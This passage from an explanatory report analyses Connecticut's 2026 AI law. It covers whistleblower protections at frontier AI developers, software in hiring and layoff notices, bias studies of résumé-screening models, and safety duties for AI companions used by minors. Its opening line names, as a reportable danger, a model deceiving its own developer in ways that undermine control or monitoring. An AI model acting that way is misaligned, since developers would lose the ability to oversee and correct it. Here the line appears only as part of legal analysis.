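- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that undermines the developer's control or monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk

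Section 2 covers an employee who tests whether a model can help make a weapon, but not a recruiter, a salesperson or an engineer who builds the payment page, even if they see the same test results. LawAI found the boundary unclear in California's nearly identical definition. A broad reading could include everyone in information security, because they help protect the model's weights, while a narrow reading could include only the team that studies catastrophic risks. Section 2 also doesn't cover the outside contractors whom companies often hire to test their models, because it applies only to employees.

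Other staff have more limited protection. A frontier developer may not have a rule that lets it punish any employee for doing what Connecticut's general whistleblower law already protects. The protected acts include reporting suspected illegal conduct to the authorities and taking part in an investigation, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (April 22, 2026).

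CBIA objected that the section duplicated existing protections, including those for employees who raise public safety concerns. That is largely true of the rule for all staff. But releasing a dangerous model may not break any law, and the rule for covered employees does not require them to show a violation.

### What the companies must do

Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice in its workplaces, send an equivalent notice to new hires, and periodically send one to remote staff. Alternatively, it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it.

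The ban on retaliation is awkwardly worded. It forbids a developer to make or enforce a "rule, regulation, policy or contract" that allows retaliation, but does not separately forbid retaliation itself. A company that dismissed someone for making a report could argue that it had no such policy, and the state could reply that the dismissal amounted to enforcing one. The Office of Legislative Research's summary treats the section as a ban on punishing employees, which is clearly its purpose.

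By January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must also set up a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees. They must give the employee who made the report reasonable updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and updates with their officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

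Suppose a tester works from home in Stamford for a large developer. In February 2027, the tester finds that a new model gives expert help in growing a dangerous virus, with details not in any public source. The company plans to release the model in April. The tester is a covered employee and may use the anonymous channel, which requires only a good-faith belief that the company's activity poses a specific and substantial danger.

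The company must then tell the tester how its investigation is going. The committee's version would have required it to investigate, eliminate any danger it confirmed and send monthly updates. Mondaq's summary still lists the first two duties, but the signed Act contains neither, so the company could report that it had looked at the results and would release the model anyway.

The company must send the report to its officers and directors within the quarter. If it accuses the chief executive of hiding the test results, the company must not send it to the chief executive. The directors could delay the release, but the Act does not require them to.

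Now suppose the company works out who wrote the report and dismisses the tester in May. LawAI warns that this is a real risk when only a few people may use the channel, and section 2 does not forbid the company from trying to identify the author. To be protected from retaliation, the tester needs "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger exists, which is a stricter standard than good faith. The virus results would probably meet it. A colleague could report an honest but poorly supported suspicion through the channel and still have no protection from retaliation.

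The tester could complain to Attorney General Tong, who can sue in the Superior Court in Hartford. Section 2 does not give the tester a right to sue, but it leaves remedies under other laws in place.

### Whether a $1,000 penalty can deter

A large frontier developer has at least $500 million in annual revenue and can owe at most $1,000 for one violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1,000 in about 63 seconds. If it failed to notify 200 covered employees and a court counted each omission as a separate violation, it could owe up to $200,000, or 0.04% of its annual revenue.

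The court's other powers matter more. It can issue an injunction, for example ordering the company to create the missing channel or withdraw an unlawful policy. The order stays in force during an appeal, so the company cannot use one to delay compliance for a year or two. The court might also order the company to rehire the tester, since the Act allows "equitable relief" without listing its forms.

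If the state wins, the company must also pay for the investigation, expert witnesses and the state's lawyers. In a complicated case these costs could far exceed the penalty, and being able to recover them would make it easier for a small office to sue. But the office has to pay them first and recovers nothing if it loses.

These powers give a company good reason to set up the channel and send the notices, since it would gain little by refusing. They do less to prevent retaliation. A company that fires a critic risks a small penalty, legal costs, bad publicity and perhaps an order to rehire, but only if the employee complains and Tong decides to sue.

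### What California and New York require

Much of section 2 follows the whistleblower part of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, but Connecticut did not adopt the rest of that law. By contrast, New York's legislature removed the whistleblower section from its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 and kept the duties to publish and report.

| | Connecticut, section 2 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
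|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Published safety framework | No | Large developers | Large developers |
| Published report on each new frontier model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Critical safety incidents | No report to the state | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Updates to an anonymous reporter | "Reasonable" | Monthly | No rule |
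| Maximum penalty for breaking publication and reporting rules | No such rules | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Employees who see their company break its framework can report this to the state as a violation of law. Connecticut law gives employees no such benchmark. People in Connecticut can read the frameworks that the same companies publish for California, but Attorney General William Tong cannot enforce them under section 2 and receives no incident reports. Connecticut's planned trial of outside checks on models is voluntary.

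The law firm Freshfields' *Connecticut Poised to Enact One of the Nation's Most Comprehensive AI Laws* (2026) calls the $1,000 penalty modest compared with those in the other two laws. However, the million-dollar penalties in those laws are for violating the duties to publish and report. For retaliation, the closer comparison is California's fine of up to $10,000, which LawAI also considers far too small for companies of this size.

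California relies more on employees' own lawsuits. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says employees can seek damages, an injunction and lawyers' fees. An employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. For the tester, the most important omission from Connecticut's act is this right to sue, because the tester has to persuade Attorney General Tong to bring a case.

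New York's general whistleblower law gives employees protections beyond those in the RAISE Act, which leaves them intact. The general law covers anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's actions endanger public health and safety (Caffera, 2021, *New York Expands Protections for Whistleblowers*). It also covers independent contractors, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore have more protection than a covered employee in Connecticut.

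New York has also set up more enforcement for its law. Its financial regulator opened the registration portal on November 10, 2026, and will charge large developers for the cost of oversight. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

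## Hiring, firing and layoffs, from October 2026 to October 2027

Any employer in Connecticut may use software to choose among applicants or to replace staff. Since October 1, 2026, employers have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination complaint by blaming a program, and those that announce mass layoffs have had to tell the state whether AI is involved. The duty to notify applicants and employees takes effect in October 2027.

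### Software is no excuse for discrimination

Connecticut law bars employers from refusing to hire people, firing them or treating them worse because of race, age, sex, disability or other protected characteristics. Section 13 of the Act adds that using an employment decision tool "shall not be a defense" against such a complaint. Section 14 adds the same rule to a separate statute on sexual orientation and civil union status.

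An employer that bought a biased program therefore cannot escape liability by saying that the program made the choice. The vendor may be liable too. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer interviewed in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), pointed out that courts are letting claims against vendors go forward, as in a case against the software company Workday, but that this does not release the employer. Section 13 has no exception for small businesses that rely on an outside vendor, despite what some lawmakers said in the House debate.

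Both sections cover employers and their agents. The legislature did not add the new sentence to the neighboring rules on employment agencies and unions. A staffing agency might argue that this omission lets it use software as a defense, but the argument would be weak because nothing in the older law made software a defense. For the same reason, the change clarifies the law more than it extends it.

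The sections also let a court or the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and what the employer did about the results. The law firm Ogletree Deakins calls such testing a "mitigating factor". Proskauer, another law firm, sees an incentive for employers to test a tool before using it, or to buy one that its developer has tested (*Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the 2025 amendments to the state's privacy law had already made testing easier by letting companies process personal data internally for that purpose.

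The Act does not guarantee that testing will count in an employer's favor. An employer that found a problem and did nothing would have created evidence against itself. Some employers may decide it is safer not to test, but they would then have little to show the commission if somebody complained.

### When a program passes 12% of men and 7% of women

Suppose the Hartford insurer's program ranks 400 applicants for a job, 250 men and 150 women, and passes the top 40 to a recruiter.

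| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 250 | 150 |
| Passed to the recruiter | 30 | 10 |
| Selection rate | 12% | 6.7% |

The women's rate is 56% of the men's. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

The gap could still be luck. If the program ignored sex, about 15 of the 40 would be women on average, and ten or fewer would be women about 6% of the time. Courts usually want stronger evidence than that. But if the insurer filled ten such jobs with the same results, 100 women would have reached the recruiter instead of the expected 150, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

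Connecticut law probably allows a disparate impact claim based on figures like these, which requires no proof that anybody meant to disadvantage women. Connecticut's courts generally follow federal precedent when they interpret the state's employment discrimination law, and federal courts have accepted disparate impact claims since 1971. The law firm Paul Hastings thinks that the Act's sentence on testing largely concerns such claims, a reading that makes sense only if people can bring them. There is still some room for argument, because the statute forbids discrimination "because of" sex and, unlike the state's 2023 law on government AI, does not mention disparate impact.

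Unequal outcomes are enough to start such a case, but the employer can win by showing that its criteria are related to the job and necessary for the business. The insurer would have a good defense if the program favored applicants with a state adjuster's license and more men had one, but not if it favored people who had played lacrosse.

The insurer could not defend itself by hiring plenty of women from the final 40. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1982 in *Connecticut v. Teal*, a case against the state. About 54% of Black candidates for promotion had passed a written test, compared with nearly 80% of white candidates. Connecticut then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, but the Court held that this did not excuse the test, because the test had excluded individual people at the first stage. A program that cuts 400 candidates to 40 also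 excludes people at the first stage.

A rejected woman sees only her own rejection. The insurer and its vendor have the figures in the table, and she would normally need to file a formal complaint to get them.

### One new question about mass layoffs

Federal law requires larger employers to file a WARN notice, an advance warning of a mass layoff or plant closing. According to the Connecticut Department of Labor's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)*, the rule applies to employers with 100 or more full-time workers, which must give 60 days' notice in any of these cases:

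- a site or an operating unit closes and at least 50 full-time workers lose their jobs
- a layoff hits 50 to 499 full-time workers who make up at least 33% of the staff at one site
- a layoff hits 500 or more full-time workers at one site

Section 26 of the Act requires an employer that files such a notice to tell the department whether the layoffs are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change". It does not require the employer to tell the workers, and it does not require the department to publish the answers.

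Many job losses will not require a WARN notice, so employers will not have to answer the question about them. If the insurer had 300 people in its Hartford office and dismissed 60 claims processors after automating their work, it would not have to file a notice, because it would have cut only 20% of the site's staff. It would have to file if it dismissed 100, a third of the staff. An employer that stops hiring or does not replace people who leave does not have to file either, however much work it has automated.

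The Act lets the labor commissioner decide what form the answer takes. Before the Act took effect, employers sent the notice as a letter on company letterhead, giving the site, the date, the number of workers and a contact. As of early December 2026, the department did not appear to have published a form for the new answer, and no filing in which a Connecticut employer blamed AI for layoffs appeared to have come to light.

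### New York's unticked box

New York has asked employers a similar question since March 2025. Its form has a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and employers that tick it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation. New York's law also covers smaller layoffs than the federal one. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* that it can apply when 25 people lose their jobs. Employers must usually give 90 days' notice.

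None of the 160 companies ticked the box. If technology had contributed to layoffs at one company in 20, and all of them had answered accurately, about eight should have ticked it, and the chance of none doing so would be less than one in 3,000. If it had contributed at only one company in 100, the chance of none doing so would be about one in five. So either technology seldom contributed to large layoffs in New York, or some employers did not report it.

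There is reason to suspect the second. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, counted 142,393 that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to Giella. These made up 21% of all cuts announced in the 2026 period. Consumer goods makers and insurers were among the companies citing AI in November, and insurance is Connecticut's largest industry. The figures show that many employers name AI when they announce cuts, but they do not prove that New York employers gave false answers. They are national, they count jobs rather than companies, and most of the 2026 cuts came after New York's first year.

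Employers have several reasons to leave the box empty. According to the National Law Review article, New York added the question without changing its statute, so some employers may think the answer is optional. They may also not know what counts as automation, or whether it must be the only cause of a layoff. Layoffs usually have more than one cause, so an insurer that loses customers, buys claims software and then dismisses 100 people can honestly attribute the layoff to falling sales.

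Publicity also affects whether companies attribute layoffs to AI, so their statements are not a reliable measure of what AI did. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) reports that Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of a company that sells software for managing layoffs, told Bloomberg there was "real reputational risk" in blaming AI. Announcements to investors could have the opposite bias, because a company may prefer to present cuts as modernization than to admit that business is bad.

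Connecticut has fixed one of these problems by putting the duty in the statute, so employers cannot treat it as optional. The phrase "related to" also suggests that AI need not be the only cause. In other respects, Connecticut's question is weaker than New York's. It groups AI with every other technological change, so a "yes" could refer to a chatbot or a new conveyor belt. The Act does not require the employer to name the technology, and it sets no penalty for a wrong answer.

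The words "the employer's use" leave another gap. A translation agency that lays off staff because its clients have switched to chatbots could answer "no", since the clients are the ones using AI, unless the Labor Department reads "another technological change" to cover changes outside the company. Goldfarb told Giella, about New York's version, that without guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Connecticut's labor commissioner could settle the question with clear instructions, and could also ask employers to name the technology.

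California and New York have sought more information about AI's effects on jobs. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026. From July 2027, employers in California must tell affected workers if AI or other automation caused a mass layoff, and the state must publish a summary every quarter. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors and labor leaders were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). A yearly report could reveal a hiring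 freeze, which a layoff notice would not. Connecticut has instead asked university researchers to recommend better ways to track job losses from AI.

### Which tools count from October 2027

The notice rules cover a tool only if it processes personal data and its output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. Section 7 defines this as a factor that "meaningfully alters the outcome" for a person in the state. The output can be a score, a ranking, a recommendation, a classification or a constraint, such as a filter that removes applicants without a degree.

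The decisions include hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal, renewal of employment, selection for training or an apprenticeship, and the terms and conditions of a job. They do not include minor changes to someone's tasks or hours, or decisions about health and safety, scheduling and planning, or productivity monitoring. CBIA's fear that scheduling software would require notices was therefore largely unfounded.

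The exclusion for productivity monitoring is harder to apply. A warehouse doesn't have to give notice under these rules to use a program that counts the boxes each packer fills. If it then uses the count to dismiss the ten slowest packers, that is a discharge decision, which the rules cover. The warehouse could argue that the dismissals were part of productivity monitoring, but a court should be reluctant to accept that reading because it would let employers avoid the notice for many dismissals.

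Besides office software that does not materially influence a decision, the Act leaves out systems whose role in one is incidental, and descriptive or statistical information that nobody relies on to make one. Proskauer warns that the Act does not explain "meaningfully alters", and advises employers to look at what a tool does in practice instead of what its maker calls it. The same ranking could fall on either side of the line:

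| How the recruiter uses a ranking of 400 applicants | Is it a substantial factor? |
|---|---|
| Reads only the top 40 | Yes, since the ranking alone rejects 360 people |
| Reads from the top and stops after finding enough good candidates | Almost certainly |
| Reads all 400, picks 40, then looks at the scores | Only if the scores change some of the choices |
| Uses the program to count how many people applied from each town | No |

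The test depends on the outcome of a decision, but the notice is due before the decision is made. In the third case, the recruiter cannot know in advance whether a score will change the outcome for any candidate. An employer that wants to be safe will have to send the notice to everyone, which takes little work once the notice is written. But an employer can also convince itself that no notice is needed because its recruiters always make up their own minds.

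The Future of Privacy Forum considers Connecticut's test narrower than the one in Colorado's 2024 law, which covered systems merely "capable of altering" a decision. That wording would have covered the third case whether or not any choice changed.

The duties probably cover tools that employers installed before October 1, 2027. They apply to anyone who "deploys" a tool on or after that date, and to deploy means to put into use. An insurer that installed its program in 2025 could argue that it deployed the program then and owes nobody a notice. But section 10 refers to deploying a tool to generate an output for a decision about a particular person, which suggests that each new use counts. Proskauer likewise assumes that the rules cover tools "in use" on or after that date. The insurer's reading would exempt most of the tools that employers already have, and it is hard to believe that legislators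 intended this.

### The disclosure and the written notice

Section 9 applies to tools meant to interact with people, such as a chatbot that conducts first interviews. The employer must make sure that applicants and employees who interact with such a tool are told in plain language that they are doing so, unless a reasonable person would find it obvious. It might be obvious with a page of multiple-choice questions that gives an instant score, but probably not with an automated telephone interviewer that has a natural voice.

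A program that ranks résumés in the background does not talk to anybody, so section 9 may not apply to it. Section 10 does. Before the decision, the employer must give the applicant or employee a written notice with six items. For the insurer's ranking program they might look like this:

| What the notice must disclose | What the insurer might write |
|---|---|
| That the employer has deployed an employment decision tool | "We use automated software to assess applications." |
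| The tool's purpose and the nature of the decision | It ranks applicants, and the ranking helps decide whom to interview for a claims job |
| The tool's trade name | The product name under which the vendor sells it |
| The categories of personal data, and how the tool will assess them | Work history, education and skills, which it compares with the job description |
| The sources of the data | The résumé and the online application form |
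| Contact information for the employer | An email address in the personnel office |

The fourth item is the most useful, but vague wording can easily make it useless. "Compares your experience with the job description" is true of almost any screening program, and an applicant wouldn't learn from it whether a two-year gap in employment lowers their score by 1 point or 50. The Act sets no standard of detail and no minimum time between the notice and the decision. The insurer could put the notice on the application page and run the ranking a minute after the applicant applies.

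### What the vendor must supply

Section 8 requires the developer of a tool to give the employer all the information it needs for its notices, because an employer that buys a tool often does not know how it works. A developer can also agree in a binding contract to take over the notices. The contract must make clear which duties the developer has assumed. This arrangement would suit many small employers, because applicants often apply through the vendor's website.

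The developer has to give the employer this information only if somebody advertised, marketed, configured, contracted for, sold or licensed the tool for influencing employment decisions. If a manager at a small firm pasted 30 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asked for the best five, the output would decide who gets an interview, so the firm would have to notify all 30 applicants. But the chatbot's developer may not have to tell the firm anything, and the firm would have to describe how the chatbot assesses people without knowing much about it. A firm like this may also be the least likely of all covered employers to have heard of the rules.

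Section 11 lets developers and employers withhold trade secrets and other legally protected information. Whoever does so must notify the person who would have received the information and give the reason. If the vendor won't tell the insurer how the program weighs a gap in employment, it must tell the insurer that it is withholding this and why. The insurer then does not have that information to give the applicant. It is unclear whether the insurer must tell the applicant about the vendor's refusal, because the insurer itself is not withholding anything.

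### One applicant among 400

Suppose a woman from New Britain applies for the insurer's claims job in November 2027. She spent nine years handling claims for another company and then two years caring for a parent. The application page shows her the notice. If she objects to the software, she can withdraw, but the Act gives her no right to ask for a person to review her application instead.

The program ranks her 112th, and the recruiter reads only the top 40 résumés. A week later she receives a form rejection email. She knows from the notice that software helped make the decision, which product it was and what kinds of data it used, but she does not know her rank, how far she scored below the 40th candidate, or whether the two years counted against her.

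She can write to the address in the notice, but the insurer does not have to give her reasons, because legislators dropped that duty in April 2026. The Act also does not let her correct a mistake, such as the program misreading her dates and giving her five years of experience instead of nine. She has no right to an appeal or to human review. The right to question automated decisions under the 2025 privacy amendments may not help either, because the privacy law excludes people acting in an employment context, which may well include job applicants.

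If the notice had been missing, she could have complained to the Attorney General, who may give an employer a chance to correct violations that occur before 2028. If she suspects discrimination, she can go to the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities. The notice helps her there because it identifies a product she can name in the complaint, and the insurer cannot blame the product for the result. But a polite email gives her no reason to suspect discrimination.

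The Act does not require the insurer to look for problems, either by commissioning a bias audit, which compares the results for different groups, or by carrying out an impact assessment like those in the earlier bills. Nobody has to produce the table showing that 12% of men and 6.7% of women got through.

### Tests of résumé-screening models

Researchers have produced such tables by giving screening models identical résumés under different names, in studies such as the University of Washington research that Maroney cited in 2025. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) used more than 500 real résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The researchers put names typical of Black or white men and women on the résumés and had three language models measure how closely each résumé matched each job. The models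 significantly favored white-associated names in 85.1% of the comparisons and female-associated names in 11.1%.

The 85.1% figure is a share of comparisons, each covering one model and one occupation, so it does not mean that a Black applicant loses 85 jobs in 100. A model can show a consistent preference that is too small to matter for most applicants.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how large these biases are. Several leading models scored about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names. Black men again received lower scores than comparable white men, but women scored higher than comparable men. These differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by an estimated 1 to 3 percentage points.

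Where only 10% of applicants get through, as at the insurer, losing 2 percentage points would cut an applicant's chance by a fifth. A popular tool would also repeat the effect at every employer that used it.

The two studies had similar results for Black men but different results for women. They used different kinds of models and different scoring methods, and developers have since replaced most of these models. A Connecticut employer therefore can't tell from either study whether the product it buys in 2027 will favor men, women or neither. It can find out only by testing that product, preferably on its own applicants.

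### New York City's audit law

New York City requires such tests under Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates for sexes and racial groups, much as in the insurer's table. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city.

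Very little of this has appeared in public. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13, less than 5% in each case.

The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit. The city's rules cover a tool only if employers rely on it alone, give it more weight than any other criterion or let it override human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. When a company posts no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, has concluded that the law does not apply or has no such tool. The 373 employers without a published audit probably include all three kinds.

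Some of the silent companies do appear to have violated the law. The city agency responsible for enforcement reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published by the New York State Comptroller's office in December 2025, found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Connecticut's "substantial factor" test is wider than New York City's, since a score can alter an outcome without outweighing everything else. But Connecticut employers will also decide for themselves whether the rules cover them. Students could not repeat the New York study in Connecticut by looking at company websites, and would have to apply for jobs or ask people who have.

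### Whether notice is enough

One argument for requiring only notice is that it costs employers less. A restaurant or nursing home can adapt its vendor's notice in an afternoon, while an independent audit costs money every year, and its results may mean little for an employer that hires six people. Supporters can also argue that discrimination law already forbids biased tools and that notice helps applicants use that law.

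New York's audit requirement produced few audits, which seems to strengthen this case, but the students found even fewer notices there. The law's weak points were its narrow definition and the lack of enforcement, and a law that requires only notices can have the same problems.

The main argument against relying on notice is that discrimination by a ranking program is visible only in the results for a whole group of applicants. The woman from New Britain could read a perfect notice in full and still not know that the program passed men at nearly twice the rate of women. The insurer would learn this from an audit before it rejected anybody. The Labor Committee's bill, SB 435, would have gone further and barred employers from using a tool with that result until they had corrected it.

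Notices may also become so common that people stop reading them. If most large employers use screening software, an applicant who withdraws in protest will find the same notice when applying elsewhere.

The duty to give the tool's trade name partly addresses this problem. A union or civil rights group could collect notices from its members and learn, for example, that 50 employers use the same product. Researchers could then try to test that product as they have tested language models. This would take effort and probably the vendor's cooperation, but without the names, outsiders wouldn't know which products to test.

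Goldfarb told Giella that employers who commission independent bias audits "and fix what they find" should get credit for it. Sections 13 and 14 allow something like this, but the credit helps only an employer that expects a complaint. A large insurer with lawyers and thousands of applicants has reason to expect one and will probably test its program. A smaller firm has much less reason to pay for an audit if its rejected applicants never learn how the program treated other people.

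## AI companions and the limits on what they may do with minors, from January 2027

Sections 4 to 6 of the Act, which take effect on January 1, 2027, define an AI companion, set duties toward users of every age, and restrict what a companion may do with users under 18. Employers that use hiring software mostly have to tell people about it, but companies that offer AI companions will also have to control how the product behaves.

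### What the definition covers

A system meets the basic definition if it lets people talk to it in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses, and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, a company cannot avoid the rules merely by saying it built the product for office work. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, expects similar wording in California's and Washington State's laws to cover tutors and general assistants. California also requires that the system be able to meet a user's social needs, which Connecticut and Washington do not.

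Seven exclusions narrow the definition:

- chatbots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity, education or financial services, unless someone markets them to consumers as companions
- video game chatbots that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or other unrelated topics
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to create emotional attachment
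- narrow school tools that serve specific curriculum goals and offer no open-ended companionship
- certain systems that support medical treatment
- narrow tools for one topic or task, unless their main function is to discuss mental health
- companies that supply a model to somebody else and do not solely determine how it reaches users

The rules also protect only people who use a companion for personal purposes in Connecticut.

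| Product | Is it an AI companion? |
|---|---|
| A general chatbot that remembers earlier conversations | Probably |
| A game shopkeeper that can discuss only swords and quests | No |
| The same shopkeeper, if it will also talk about the player's bad day at school | Probably |
| An airline's customer service bot | No, if the airline uses it only for service and nobody sells it as a friend |
| A homework tool that explains algebra | No |
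| A homework tool that also chats about friends and feelings | Probably |

No exclusion fits a general-purpose chatbot, because people use it for many different purposes. If the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, its maker could argue that it cannot sustain a relationship, though the state could reply that a user can continue an old conversation.

The exclusion for game characters applies only if the character cannot discuss the forbidden topics. A shopkeeper character that runs on a general language model could lose the exclusion if players can get it to talk about self-harm.

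Several exclusions could cover homework tools. The one for school tools is narrow, but the one for business chatbots also lists education and does not require a classroom, so a tutoring app for use at home could qualify. But it would be hard to argue that the app is "used only" for education if a lonely 13-year-old talks to it about something else every night.

### How the exclusions grew in April

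The text changed shortly before the Senate vote. An earlier strike-all amendment, LCO 4261, had only five exclusions and was stricter in other ways.

| | LCO 4261 | Signed Act |
|---|---|---|
| Business chatbots | Excluded unless they sustain a relationship and tend to create emotional attachment | Excluded unless marketed to consumers as companions |
| Narrow, task-specific tools | No exclusion | Excluded unless mainly for mental health |
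| Suppliers of models | No exclusion | Excluded if they do not solely determine the use |
| Safeguards for minors | "Reasonable measures" | Measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" |
| Manipulative techniques | Eight examples | A list of eight |

Under LCO 4261, a bank's chatbot with a warm personality could have counted as an AI companion because customers grew attached to it. Under the Act, it counts as one only if the bank markets it as a companion or people use it for something outside the listed purposes.

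The exclusion for suppliers matters most when a startup builds a "virtual best friend" on a large developer's model. Because the startup chose how to use the model and designed the app, the startup, not the developer, is the operator. If the startup goes bankrupt, the state cannot enforce these sections against the developer.

A court should reject any argument that this exclusion covers a developer's own general chatbot. A developer might make that argument because the wording covers anyone who provides a system to "another individual or entity" without solely determining its use, and the user of a general chatbot is an individual who decides what to use it for. But that reading would exempt nearly every general chatbot, and the clause mentions "end users" separately from the person who receives the system.

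### Duties toward every user

Section 5 requires a safety protocol before an operator offers a companion to anybody, adults included. The protocol has to work in this order:

1. It uses "evidence-based methods" to detect statements that clearly indicate a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence, and it keeps the companion from encouraging any of these.
2. When it detects such a statement, it refers the user to suitable help, including the 988 suicide prevention line.
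3. If the user makes another such statement after that referral, it refers the user to mental health services in a way that fits clinical best practice.

The word "clearly" leaves room for dispute. "I am going to kill myself tonight" plainly meets that standard, but an operator could argue that "nobody would notice if I weren't around" does not. The Act does not require the operator to end the conversation, bring in a human or alert a parent.

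Most states limit their protocols to suicide and self-harm. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover harm to others or imminent violence, while Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. Connecticut covers disordered eating only in its rules for minors.

The operator must post the protocol prominently on its website. Connecticut does not require the operator to publish how often it refers users to help, although Oregon and Washington do, according to Gluck's comparison.

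The operator also needs reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human, including when somebody asks. This could affect fiction, since the measures should prevent a "yes" even when an adult asks a detective played by the companion whether he is human.

### Three and a half hours of conversation

If an AI companion would lead a reasonable person to think it was human, its operator must also notify the user that it is an AI companion. The operator can keep a written notice on the screen throughout. Otherwise it must give notice at the start of the first conversation in any 24-hour period and repeat it during continuous use, at least hourly for minors and once in each three-hour period for adults.

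Suppose a 15-year-old and an adult both start chatting at 4:00 p.m. and continue without a break until 7:30. With repeated notices, the latest safe times are these:

| Time | 15-year-old | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | Notice | Notice |
| 5:00 | Notice | |
| 6:00 | Notice | |
| 7:00 | Notice | Notice |
| Total | 4 | 2 |

An operator could argue that the adult's second notice isn't required, because the notice at 4:00 covered the first three-hour period and the second period had barely begun when the chat ended. Giving the second notice by 7:00 avoids the dispute.

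If both users return at 9:00 p.m., neither needs another opening notice, because less than 24 hours have passed. The Act does not define how long a pause must be to interrupt "continuous" use. A teenager who chats for 50 minutes four times in one evening might see one notice in 200 minutes. Gluck finds a similar ambiguity in California's law.

A 15-year-old who uses a well-known chatbot may get no notices that it is software. Connecticut requires them only if a reasonable person would believe the chatbot is human, and people who open a well-known chatbot already know it isn't. Washington requires hourly notices to known minors whether or not the chatbot could pass for human. The Future of Privacy Forum expects some operators to use the hourly interval for everyone, since that is simpler than sorting users by age.

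Notices help keep users from mistaking a companion for a person, but they do much less to prevent attachment, because a teenager can know that a companion is a machine and still depend on it.

### What the bar on romance and sex requires

Section 6 is more complicated than news coverage has made it sound. The signed text published by the Connecticut General Assembly does not contain the test described in IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026), which reported that companies could not offer minors a chatbot if it was reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot could engage in romantic or sexual interaction.

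The Act forbids an operator to provide a companion to someone it knows, or has reason to believe, is under 18 unless it has measures to prevent "any romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction" with that user. The measures must meet or exceed industry standards. An operator that provides a companion to such a user without these measures breaks the law even if no prohibited interaction occurs, while a single prohibited interaction does not necessarily put an operator with adequate measures in violation.

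An interaction can be "romantic" without being sexual, as when a companion calls itself a 14-year-old's boyfriend. Explaining the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* or advising a teenager on how to ask someone to a dance should be fine, because the companion is not taking part in a romance. Reading Romeo's lines to a student who is rehearsing Juliet is harder to classify.

The operator also needs measures to stop the companion from encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, disordered eating, or illegal use of alcohol or drugs. The companion may not discourage a minor from seeking help from a mental health professional or an appropriate adult, and it may offer mental health services only under separate conditions.

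The Act refers to "industry standards" but does not name any. If the main companies agree on strong safeguards, the phrase could require more than a court would have demanded under "reasonable measures". If most of them do little, an operator could argue that it has met the standard by doing the same. The Attorney General would then have to show that a better standard exists, perhaps with the help of outside experts.

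An adult investigator can check for violations by opening an account, claiming to be 15 and seeing what the companion does. This works because the operator's duty depends on what it has reason to believe about the user's age.

### Eight ways to keep a minor talking

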